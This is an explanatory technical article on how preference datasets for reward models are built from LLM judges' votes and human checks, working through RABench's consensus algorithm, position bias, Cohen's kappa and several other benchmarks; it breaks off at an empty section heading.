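# Aggregating preference rankings by majority vote of LLM judges and human verification

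## From several judges' opinions to one preference order

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which is better. Its smallest unit is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A ranking orders three or more responses to one prompt from best to worst. AI developers use this data mainly to train and test reward models, which give each response a score meant to reflect how much people would like it. People originally supplied the labels, but many now come from a panel of LLM judges, several language models that assess the same responses separately. A program merges their opinions, and people check some or all of the results.

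A "chosen" response is one judged better than the alternatives. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every response to a prompt may be wrong, and that a model can still learn from a label that marks the less wrong one.

### What a reward model does with a preference pair

In the basic recipe that Lambert gives for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

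P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives the higher-scored response 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the recorded winners. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call this practice common and successful, but add that it had been unclear why a formula for matches between players should work when each response is compared with so few others.

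This kind of training needs pairs, so each ranking must first be converted into pairs. A ranking of n responses gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each response is paired with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. The labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, according to the lecture notes *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The labels from one ranking are far from independent, though. If a judge wrongly puts the worst of ten responses first, that one mistake makes nine of the 45 pairs wrong.

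### Why people alone are slow and costly

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately hard question about a document. At that pace, comparing all 45 pairs among ten responses would take more than five hours, although an annotator who had already read all ten would presumably speed up. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

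As of 2026, Lambert puts one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and one AI preference at under a cent. He gives about $500,000 as an example of a small contract with a data vendor, and a typical contract delivers its data over six weeks. Part of the human price pays for work that is thrown out. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and models decide whether "they" means one person or several, crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The cost rose to $93.33 once the researchers had excluded unreliable workers, whom they still had to pay.

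The price gap between human and LLM labels depends heavily on the model. For hate-speech labels, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cent per GPT-5.2 label. For sentiment labels, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates about 36 cents per example with the much more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the combined cost of £0.41 for three crowdworkers. Neither task is preference labelling, where the texts are usually longer.

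Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias, so the cheaper AI labels are not simply worse. The results in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) fit this rule. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged 27,734 pairs from human preference datasets, and they agreed with one another on about 82% of pairs and with the human labels on about 70%. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right, which is the main reason to keep people in the process.

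### Scores, choices and rankings

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms that an LLM judge's opinion can take. A pointwise judge scores each response on its own, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge orders the whole set. Lambert also describes graded pairwise scales, including five-point scales that run from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better", and eight-point scales that don't allow ties. Developers commonly collapse these grades into A or B before training a reward model.

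Sorting a judge's scores gives a ranking, sometimes with ties. If a judge scores four responses 8, 7, 7 and 6, five of the six pairs have a winner and one is a tie. Such ties are common because judges use little of the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites earlier work on paper reviewing in which most absolute scores were 6 or 7. A preference dataset need not include every pair. For UltraFeedback, which has model-written scores for four responses per prompt, a common method is to pair the top-scoring response with a random lower-scoring one.

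A ranking gives a preference for every pair of items, but it doesn't show how large each preference is. The first and second items may be nearly equal while the third is far worse, yet all three pairs look equally certain in the data.

Turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking is harder. The simplest method is to count each response's wins. Another is to fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts, which estimates a strength for each response and so gives scores as well as an order. A third is Elo, the chess rating system, which updates after every comparison and so depends on the sequence of comparisons. None of these methods removes the problem that the verdicts may not fit any order. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A panel's majority preferences can form the same loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even when every judge is consistent.

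### The pipeline, step by step

Dataset builders first decide which models will write the responses, and how many per prompt. Lambert reports a working assumption that responses should come from the model being trained or closely related models. UltraFeedback used seventeen models instead, according to *Datasets for Large Language Models* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024). The choice affects every later step because two good responses are harder to compare than a good one and a bad one.

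Next the builders remove the names of the source models and shuffle the responses. This does not hide a model's style or its habits, such as refusing risky requests. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 favoured the OpenAI response and people did not, the relevant feature concerned whether a response fulfilled or refused a harmful request, which likely accounts for some of the gap.

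Next, the builders collect the judges' opinions. They choose the judges, the form of the output and the number of times to ask, since one query may not give a stable verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines the flip rate for repeated runs of the same question as one minus the share of the most frequent verdict. If ten runs give A seven times, B twice and a tie once, the flip rate is 0.3.

An aggregation method is any rule or model that turns several judges' opinions into one label or order. Majority vote takes the option that more than half of the judges support. Three votes out of five produce the same label as five out of five, so a builder who wants stronger agreement may require four. To combine whole rankings, builders need other methods, such as the Borda and Kemeny rules from voting theory or the consensus algorithm of RABench, a dataset with four LLM judges and two human checkers.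 How much any method gains from extra judges depends on correlated errors, which are mistakes that judges make on the same items more often than independent judges would.

Some items will have no majority. Four judges can split two against two, and three judges with a tie option can return one vote each for A, B and "tie". Sometimes a judge gives no usable answer. In the 300 items that *TaP* (2025) sampled to check its LLM labels, this happened at most seven times. Dataset builders can record a tie, add a judge, pass the item to a person or drop it. Dropping is the easiest option, but it leaves only the items on which judges agree, so any agreement figure calculated from them overstates how often the judges agree.

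In the final step, human verification, people accept, correct or discard the labels that the models proposed. The builders decide whether people check everything, a random sample or only the disputed items, and whether the checkers see the proposed label before judging the pair themselves. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels from LLMs under human guidance matched the gold labels (those that the researchers treated as correct) more often than labels from people without LLM tools, especially on objective tasks. The annotators also repeatedly found pairs for which even trained people could not confidently say which response was better. Further checking will not produce a trustworthy winner for such a pair, so the builders must either keep a doubtful label or discard the pair.

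### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by asking a judge to compare the same two responses twice, with their order reversed the second time. A consistent judge picks the same response both times, while a strongly biased one picks the same position. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them, a small Qwen3 model on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Newer judges still have the problem, and the eight in *LLMAdBench* (2026) had an average swap error of 31.4%.

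The size of the bias varies widely between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on a set of text summaries and chose the later text both times in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 and favoured one position much less strongly. The direction of the bias can also change within one model. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found that when GPT-5.4-mini's verdict flipped, it had favoured the first text in 97% of pairs of school reading texts but in 3% of pairs of student essays. A builder therefore cannot correct for the bias by applying a fixed penalty to one position.

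The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a win only when the two verdicts agree, as in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026). If the verdicts differ, the pair counts as a tie. This doubles the number of queries. With four judges and 45 pairs, a single prompt needs 360 queries, which cost at most $3.60 at a cent each. At 36 cents each, they would cost about $130, more than the $45 one person would charge to judge the same pairs at a dollar each. The remedy is impractical for listwise judging because ten responses have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so builders can only shuffle the responses and perhaps repeat the judging. Swapping also doesn't help against a judge that always picks the longer response, because it picks the same response in both orders.

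Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about flips. In their data, most flips occur on pairs of nearly equal quality, where mistakes barely affect a ranking. The small model Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the reading-text pairs, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human one, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78%. Their evidence covers six judges and two sets of school texts, so it may not carry over to chatbot answers. Their argument also concerns rankings, not datasets of separate pairs. In such a dataset, a close pair with an arbitrary label counts as much in training as a clear one, so it makes sense to treat the flip as a tie or drop the pair.

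### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can look impressive when one label dominates. Suppose two people each check the same 100 labels from a panel and accept or reject every one:

| | Second person accepts | Second person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First person accepts | 88 | 5 |
| First person rejects | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 of 100. But each of them accepts 93% of the labels, and two people who accepted 93% at random would agree on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 87% of the items anyway. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get beyond that:

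kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. If each checker had accepted half of the labels and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. The low value reflects how little evidence the table contains about rejections, which a check is meant to find, and does not prove that the checkers were careless. At least one checker rejected 12 labels, and both rejected only two of those.

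When dataset builders shuffle responses properly, A and B each win about half the time, so two judges would agree by chance about 50% of the time. At that rate, the 70% agreement between GPT-5.1 and the human labels in Wedgwood and colleagues' data gives a kappa of about 0.40. Raw agreement is most misleading for human verification, because checkers accept most of what they see and so would often agree by chance.

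### Kinds of evidence

The papers behind published datasets show which choices the builders made, but they seldom test the options the builders passed over. Voting theory offers proofs about which orders a merging rule can produce from given rankings, whoever the judges are. Statistical models help determine whether some judges deserve more weight, under assumptions about how judges err. Experiments are needed to measure how much a real panel gains over its best member and how many wrong labels people catch. Training runs are needed to show whether any of this yields a better reward model or chatbot.

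## A consensus ranking from four LLM judges, checked by two people

RABench is a set of 1,002 rankings for testing reward models, each merged from the outputs of four LLM judges. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how the benchmark was built and gives the merging algorithm in pseudocode that a reader can work through by hand.

Most reward models learn a single notion of a good response from their training data. RABench tests whether a model can instead apply a principle, which is a plain-language rule about what to reward. One principle in the paper is that responses should gently tease the user. Under that principle, if a user asks for the perfect way to steal a PlayStation, a joking refusal should rank above a solemn one, but a different principle could reverse that order. Existing preference labels can't be used for such a test, so Yu and colleagues had to make new ones.

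### From prompts to judged lists

Yu and colleagues put together 200 principles on the content, structure, tone, logic and style of responses, and set 50 of them aside for RABench. The prompts come from RewardBench, an older test set that covers chat, code, maths and safety. Ten language models wrote responses to the prompts, with instructions to follow a given principle. The benchmark has about 20 rankings per principle.

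The judges were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each prompt, each judge scored all the responses from 1 to 5 on how well they followed the principle, and ranked them from best to worst. The judges probably received instructions similar to the prompt Yu and colleagues print for their own reward model. In that prompt, a 5 requires perfect adherence and excellent quality, and the model must break ties between equally scored responses when it ranks them.

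Judging whole lists takes only four queries per prompt, but it rules out the usual remedy for position bias, swapping the order of two responses. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a large position effect in RewardAnything-8B, a reward model that Yu and colleagues trained on labels from much the same procedure. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests correctness, the model picked the better response 77.1% of the time when that response came first and 65.1% when it came second. The effect may have come from the judges' rankings, but it could equally have come from the underlying language model.

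The judges also scored responses from their own developers' models. The responses came from model families including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and three of the four judges are on the paper's list of models used in its experiments. This allows bias such as GPT-5.1's lean towards OpenAI's responses, described earlier. Using judges from four companies should offset some of this bias, although the algorithm gives one judge more influence than a plain vote would.

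### The consensus algorithm

The algorithm starts from each judge's ranking in turn and looks for the longest part of it that enough other judges support. In outline:

1. Take one judge's ranking. For each pair of responses in it, count the judges who gave the higher-placed response a score at least as high as the other's. The pair has support if the count reaches a threshold K, for example three of the four judges.
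2. Find the longest chain of responses in which each has support over the next. The chain may skip responses but may not reorder them.
3. Do the same for the other judges' rankings and keep the longest chain overall. This is the core of the consensus, and the judge whose ranking it came from is the source judge.
4. Append every response outside the core, in the source judge's order.
5. Adopt the source judge's scores for all the responses.

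Step 2 uses dynamic programming, a technique that builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. The program goes down the list and records, for each response i, the length L(i) of the longest chain that ends there:

L(i) = 1 + the largest L(l) among earlier responses l that have support over i,

or 1 if no earlier response does. The largest value of L is the length of the chain, and the program traces back through the list to recover its members.

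Yu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, applied to ranked sequences instead of single decisions. The three-of-four threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because the source judge will normally support its own order and a pair then needs support from only two of the other three. If those three ranked the responses at random and never gave ties, half of all pairs would still pass.

### Four judges whose preferences form a cycle

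The analysis below covers the published pseudocode, and the actual rankings may not have these faults. Wang and colleagues noted in September 2025 that RABench was not yet public. In June 2026, WisdomShell, the organisation that released the model on the sharing site Hugging Face, still listed no public datasets on its page there. The pseudocode also can't be exactly what Yu and colleagues ran, because it numbers its lists from 1 but starts a loop at 0. The real program may differ in more important ways.

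Suppose four judges score responses A, B, C and D as follows, and each ranks them in the order of its scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Judge 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Mean | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

The procedure starts with judge 1's order of A, B, C, D. Judges 1, 3 and 4 score A above B, judges 1, 2 and 4 score B above C, and judges 1, 2 and 3 score C above D. These three majorities extend the chain to length 2, then 3, then 4, so the whole order becomes the consensus. A ranks first in it and gets a 5, although judges 2, 3 and 4 score D above A and A has the lowest mean score of the four items.

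The other judges' rankings also have three votes for every step. Judge 2's order is B, C, D, A, judge 3's is C, D, A, B and judge 4's is D, A, B, C. The pseudocode replaces its best chain only when it finds a longer one, so a tie goes to the judge who comes first in the program's list. If judge 2 came first instead of judge 1, A would drop from first place to last. If the program lists the judges in the same order as the paper's text, such ties go to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

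Yu and colleagues write that at least K judges support "every pairwise preference" within the subsequence, but their pseudocode checks only neighbours, which is a weaker rule. Checking neighbours is enough for numbers, where 3 < 5 and 5 < 9 guarantee 3 < 9, but not for majority support, because a different judge can dissent at each step. With a threshold of three of four, each step can lose one judge, so after three steps the source judge may be the only one left who supports the full order. The problem disappears if K is 4, because judges who all score A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, must also score A at least as high as C.

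Checking every pair would be easy, since ten responses have only 1,024 subsets and a program can test them all almost instantly. But it would barely help in the example. A over C and B over D have two votes each, and A over D has one, so the longest core that satisfies the strict rule has two responses. If the program picked A and B from judge 1's ranking, step 4 would append C and D, and the final order would again be A, B, C, D.

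The appending step matters at least as much as the shortcut, because the pseudocode needs only one supported pair out of 45 to return a complete ranking of ten responses, with the other eight in the order one judge chose. It reports no consensus only if it finds no supported pair. The output also omits the length of the core, so a ranking that the judges almost fully agreed on looks the same as one that is mostly a single judge's opinion.

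The example is a worst case, in which each judge's order is a rotation of the others'. Judges who read the same responses will usually agree much more than this, particularly when the responses come from both small and strong models. Cycles are most likely among responses of similar quality, where a wrong order does less harm. Publishing the four judges' raw scores with the rankings would be the best check, because anyone could then count the cycles and compare core lengths.

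### Tied scores and contested responses

The pseudocode counts a judge as supporting A over B if the judge scores A at least as high as B, so a tie supports both orders. Suppose one judge scores A higher, another scores B higher, and the other two score them equally. Each order then has the support of three of the four judges, and the algorithm finds a three-quarters majority for whichever order it tries first, even though the judges with a preference are evenly split.

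A judge that scores ten responses from 1 to 5 must tie at least five of the 45 pairs, and one that uses only 3s and 4s must tie at least 20. The judges were supposed to break these ties in their rankings, but the pseudocode takes its votes from the scores and ignores the rankings, except for the source judge's own order. A stricter version could require a higher score for a vote, or take each judge's votes from its ranking.

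Responses on which the judges disagree most can also end up in the wrong place. Suppose all four judges score B, C and D at 4, 3 and 2. Judges 1 and 2 rank A best with a 5, while judges 3 and 4 rank it worst with a 1. No position for A gets three votes, so the core is B, C, D. The program then appends A at the bottom because it was left out of the core. Only two judges ranked A last, and its mean score of 3, the same as C's, would put it in the middle.

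The scores can contradict the final ranking. If judge 1 is the source judge, the program copies judge 1's scores, and the final record ranks the responses B, C, D, A with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 5, so A is ranked last but has the highest score. A reward model that puts A first would match the scores but be wrong according to the ranking.

A judge's ranking can also conflict with its scores. Yu and colleagues print a sample RewardAnything output for the PlayStation case that scores the solemn refusal 1 and another response 2, but ranks the refusal higher. If one of the four judges did the same, the program would take its order from the ranking and then count that judge as a vote against that order.

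### How closely the judges match their own consensus

Yu and colleagues also tested three of the judges as reward models on RABench. GPT-4.1 ordered 82.5% of pairs the same way as the consensus, DeepSeek-V3 80.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.8%. These results don't include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so we can't tell from them whether the consensus follows it most closely.

Even the best of the three therefore disagrees with the consensus on more than one pair in six, although its own votes helped produce that consensus. Some of this disagreement is expected, because a panel is meant to let the other judges outvote one. Some is probably noise, because a judge may not give the same verdict twice. Gemini's lower figure may partly reflect ties or unusable outputs. Its rank correlation with the consensus is a Kendall's tau of 0.60, which, if there were no ties, would mean agreeing on the order of about 80% of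 pairs. On RM-Bench, another test set, Gemini scored 36.6% on maths, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

RewardAnything-8B scored 81.9% on RABench, nearly the same as GPT-4.1, while the model it started from scored 71.3%. This comparison favours RewardAnything because its training labels came from a similar consensus procedure. Its score partly measures how well it has learned to predict the LLM judges' consensus, including any mistakes the judges share.

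Labels made by people provide a more independent test. Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench from cases where three people all agreed on whether a response met a principle. RewardAnything-8B scored 73.5% on it, compared with 89.5% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. This gap should not all be blamed on the consensus labels, because the principles are different, the Bradley-Terry model had learned from similar human data, and models that compare two responses had to be right in both orders to earn credit.

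### What the two people checked

After the algorithm ran, two people independently reviewed each item, which contained the principle, the prompt, the responses, and the merged scores and order. Each decided whether the ranking accurately reflected the principle. Yu and colleagues kept only the rankings that both accepted.

They report 89% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. The paper calls this good agreement, and on the project's website Yu and colleagues call it high. A common rule of thumb would call it moderate. The two figures together also allow a reader to estimate how many rankings the check removed, if the 89% is raw agreement. From the formula for kappa,

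0.57 = (0.89 − c) / (1 − c),

chance agreement c is about 0.744. If both people accepted the same share p of the rankings, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.744, which gives p ≈ 0.85. (The other solution, 0.15, would mean that they threw out nine rankings in ten.) They disagreed on 11% of the rankings, so the full table is roughly this:

| | Second person accepts | Second person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First person accepts | 79% | 5.5% |
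| First person rejects | 5.5% | 10% |

The two people kept about 79% of the rankings. This estimate assumes that they accepted rankings at equal rates, but it would stay at or just below 80% even if one person made all the extra rejections. Since 1,002 rankings remained, they would have checked about 1,260 and removed about 260.

People rejected a substantial share of the rankings, which suggests that the unchecked consensus is often poor. Yu and colleagues used a similar procedure, but with no human check, to produce about 4,000 training rankings for RewardAnything. At the same rejection rate, more than 800 of those would have failed a human check.

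The human check can also miss flawed rankings. When one person rejected a ranking, the other also rejected it about 63% of the time. If every rejection was justified and the two people spotted flaws independently, about 13% of the flawed rankings would have passed both, and these rankings would make up about 4% of the final benchmark. The real share could be higher, because two people are likely to miss the same subtle flaws, or lower if some rejections were mistakes.

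### What accepting a whole ranking can catch

RABench's 1,002 rankings contain 31,806 preference pairs, or about 32 each. A ranking of ten responses would give 45 pairs, so either many rankings had only eight or nine responses or the count leaves out some pairs, such as those with tied scores. Each person gave one yes or no per ranking, so each answer covered about 32 claims about which of two responses is better.

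The two people probably accepted rankings as "valid" when they looked broadly right, rather than only when every one of those claims was right. If errors were spread evenly over the pairs, the consensus would have to be right on 99.5% of them for 85% of the rankings to be free of errors. Errors probably cluster in the harder lists, which lowers the required figure, but the judges match the consensus on only 73% to 83% of pairs, which is still much lower.

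This kind of check should catch a response near the top that ignores the principle, or an excellent response that the algorithm has appended at the bottom. It is much less likely to catch a swap between the fifth and sixth responses. Someone who notices such a swap can't correct it and must either accept it or discard the other 31 pairs with it. Wang and colleagues describe RABench as "LLM-labelled" despite the human check, which seems fair because people could remove labels but not change them.

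People also can't tell from one ranking whether the judges agreed on it. In the cycle example, a checker might find judge 1's order reasonable, and also judge 2's, which puts A last instead of first, so the checker could approve whichever one the program proposed. Seeing a proposed order may also bias the checkers towards it. Yu and colleagues could have tested whether people prefer the consensus order by asking them to label a random sample of pairs without showing them the ranking.

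The large number of pairs can also make the scores look more precise than they are. For a model that scores 82%, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points if all 31,806 pairs were independent. It would be about 2.4 points if the model always got the pairs within each ranking either all right or all wrong. The true margin is probably between the two, so GPT-4.1's 0.6-point lead over RewardAnything-8B may well be noise.

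## What votes and human checks decide in other published datasets

In RABench, four judges' votes produced the rankings, and two people could only accept or reject them. Some builders of other preference datasets use model votes to pick out hard items or to decide how many people should label a pair, and one team used a panel only to audit a single judge's labels. Human checks in these datasets range from spot checks to a complete set of human labels.

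### Votes that decide the label

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Votes determine the labels in two domains, factuality and maths.

For the 475 factuality items, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary responses and others from models told to insert subtle errors. Two LLMs then judged separately whether each response was accurate, and a response got a label only if both agreed. Malik and colleagues spot-checked the results.

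Requiring two judges to agree discards some data and should make the labels more accurate, but the gain depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong about 10% of responses. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of responses and are both wrong on 1%, so about 1.2% of the remaining labels are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, no data is discarded and 10% of the labels are wrong. Each item needs four correct labels. If errors are independent across the four responses, about 5% of items have at least one wrong label in the first case and 34% in the second.

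For the 183 maths items, majority voting produced a candidate set of prompts, each with one correct and three incorrect responses. Malik and colleagues then verified every item by hand, because programs that extract the final answer from a worked solution are brittle. This suggests that the votes were the models' own final answers, with the most common one taken as correct, rather than a panel's judgements of the responses. Checking every item was probably also more practical here, because a person can work through a maths problem, whereas searching some 1,900 responses for subtle factual errors takes research.

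Across six domains, filtering and manual verification cut about 3,000 prompts to 1,865. Several kinds of filter contributed to that drop, so we can't use it to work out how often the judges were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the response labelled correct on 89.8% of the maths items and 75.5% of the factuality items. Factual errors may be harder to spot, but some of the difference could come from wrong labels.

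In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compare research reports by AI agents that search the web. Most reports are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long. The questions come from two older test sets, each with its own scoring method, and few have a clear right answer. For one set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores each report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. For the other, OpenAI's o3-mini checks which points in an expert-written rubric each report covers. The scores rank two to four reports on the same question.

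Liu and colleagues required at least three of Gemini's four sub-scores to follow the same order as the average. Because all four come from one judge, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate judges. For the second set, another model, K2-Thinking, had to agree with o3-mini's order.

They also removed easy comparisons. The best and worst reports in a group could differ by at most 10 points out of 100 in the first set and 30 in the second. This makes the test harder but the labels less certain, since neighbouring reports in a group of four from the first set differ by an average of at most 3.3 points. In one pair about training small language models, o3-mini gave one report 10 of 18 rubric points and the other 6. The largest share, 3 points, was for explaining why learning from a larger model's outputs works better than reinforcement learning. Three LLM judges without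 the rubric all preferred the lower-scoring report, which had concrete results for reinforcement learning. Whether the label is right depends on whether one accepts the rubric.

Three annotators, all with a PhD or studying for one, ranked the reports independently, then discussed their differences and discarded any item they couldn't agree on. Their agreement was 63% at first and about 85% after discussion. The 63% is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts pairs or full rankings, because two people guessing would agree on half of the pairs but on only one in 24 rankings of four. The 85% is weaker evidence than it looks, since people may defer to a confident colleague.

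Liu and colleagues write that they removed items on which people "diverged completely" from the LLM's assessment. Any disagreement about the order of two reports is complete, but people ranking four might only want to swap the middle two, and the paper doesn't specify whose order is kept in that case. It also doesn't report how many items were discarded, only that 331 remain.

A larger panel would probably have fixed only some of the mistakes that LLM judges make on these reports. Liu and colleagues studied 52 wrong judgments by Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in 63.5% of them the judge had rewarded qualities that the rubric doesn't score. All three models did this at about the same rate. The sample favours shared mistakes because it came from cases that at least two of the three models got wrong, but when an LLM classified every wrong judgment, the share was nearly the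 same. Mistakes from gaps in factual knowledge were concentrated in Qwen3, so other judges could often outvote it. But Qwen3 and Gemini both judged a real box-office figure to be fabricated because they misread the Chinese unit *yi* (100 million) as a billion, and together they would outvote the third judge.

### Votes that pick out hard items

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) was an early case of using votes to find difficult preference pairs about images, since a test is of little use if every model gets nearly everything right. The pairs came from five existing labeled datasets. Four small vision-language models, which take images as well as text, judged each pair three times with the responses in random order. Each model's verdict was the majority of its three runs, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if all four verdicts contradicted its label. This left 3,785 pairs.

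When four judges contradict a label, the pair may be hard or the label may be wrong. Suppose 5% of the original labels are wrong, and the judges unanimously contradict 10% of the right labels and half of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, a filter that keeps only the contradicted ones would keep 95 with right labels and 25 with wrong ones, raising the share of wrong labels from 5% to 21%. The pairs it keeps therefore need a human check before use.

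Three of the researchers first discarded pairs with a wrong label or two wrong responses. They then dropped pairs that differed only in style, had poor images or needed expert knowledge. Two more researchers reviewed the rest, leaving 932 of the original 3,785 pairs, a cut of 75%. At the reported 65 seconds per pair, one pass through the full set would take about 68 hours. Li and colleagues don't break the removals down by reason, so we can't tell how many labels were wrong.

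Another 318 pairs were labelled differently. These are reasoning problems that came with reference answers but no preference labels. GPT-4o proposed a label and a rationale for each of 1,204 pairs, and people checked these against the reference answers and kept 318 pairs, about a quarter. Seeing a proposal can sway a checker, but the reference answers should have limited this. On a sample of 100 items from the whole dataset, Cohen's kappa between two annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.70.

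The filter was noisy. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four filter models, so it had got all 932 filtered pairs wrong. When Li and colleagues later tested it as a judge, using the majority of five runs, it got about 22% of those pairs right. Some pairs may have entered the dataset because of unlucky runs, though differences in set-up could also have contributed. The filter still found pairs that are hard for bigger models. Gemini models scored 58% and 67% on the benchmark, compared with above 95% on randomly chosen pairs from the same kinds of task.

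*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to AI agents that browse websites, plan trips or act in simulated homes. It measured difficulty by average accuracy instead of a vote. Three small models judged ten candidate pairs per query, each in both orders, and the benchmark mainly kept pairs of medium difficulty. This should let through fewer wrong labels than keeping only pairs that every model misjudges.

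Three graduate students in AI then removed pairs in which the "rejected" response was right and the "chosen" one wrong. The dataset shrank by 21%, from 1,443 entries to 1,136. Men and colleagues attribute this to "two rounds of filtering" and elsewhere describe the rounds as automated and human, so the manual screening may not account for all of it. The judgments of which responses were correct came from the source datasets, so the students were checking those labels rather than the panel's, as was also the case for human checks in most of VL-RewardBench.

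On 100 pairs in Agent-RewardBench about pop-up windows that try to trick an agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the label 15% of the time and GPT-4o 17.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so both models systematically preferred the response labelled as worse. Men and colleagues conclude that models lack training in agent safety, which is plausible because the pop-ups are attacks on this kind of model. But a systematic labelling fault would produce the same pattern, and new annotators could check for one by relabelling the 100 pairs in a few hours.

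### Votes that decide how many people label a pair

Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026) use model votes to direct human effort in *CropReward*. Their dataset, CropBench, records which of two versions of a photograph people prefer. It has 1,019 images, each with 14 crops. Pairing all 15 versions, including the original, gives 105 pairs per image and 106,995 in all.

Five judges that can read images (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, MiMo-V2.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro) compared every pair and answered A, B or "equivalent". The split of their votes set the number of people:

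| Votes of the five judges | People assigned |
|---|---|
| 5:0:0 | 2 |
| 4:1:0 or 3:1:1 | 4 |
| 3:2:0 or 2:2:1 | 6 |

The number of people assigned depends on the leading option's margin over the runner-up. A 3:2:0 split gets six people even though the leading option has a majority, because one changed vote would reverse the result. If the assigned people disagree, one more person joins them. The majority of the human answers becomes the label. The people never see the models' votes, so they can't go along with them as RABench's checkers could.

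Even at the minimum of two people per pair, the scheme needs about 214,000 human answers, or more than 10,000 from each of the 20 graduate students who did the work. It takes less labour than assigning four people to every pair only if unanimous pairs outnumber closely split ones.

If we ignore the "equivalent" option, two people and a tie-breaker are as accurate as a majority of three, and six people and a tie-breaker are as accurate as a majority of seven. If each person has a 65% chance of being right on a contested pair, going from three people to seven raises the chance of a correct label from 72% to 80%. On an easy pair where each person is right 90% of the time, three people already reach 97%. The extra people are therefore useful where Sheng and colleagues put them, although the contested pairs probably still have less reliable labels. With three options, there may also be no majority.

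The riskiest pairs are those on which all five judges make the same mistake, because unanimous pairs get the fewest human checkers. Two people who both spot the mistake can still overrule the panel, which is a large advantage over pipelines that accept unanimous votes as labels. The thresholds seem to be a rule of thumb, whereas some escalation rules have statistical guarantees. Because people answered without seeing the judges' votes, comparing their answers with those votes would show how often people agree with a unanimous panel. A builder would want to know this before removing human checks from unanimous pairs.

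### A panel that audits one judge

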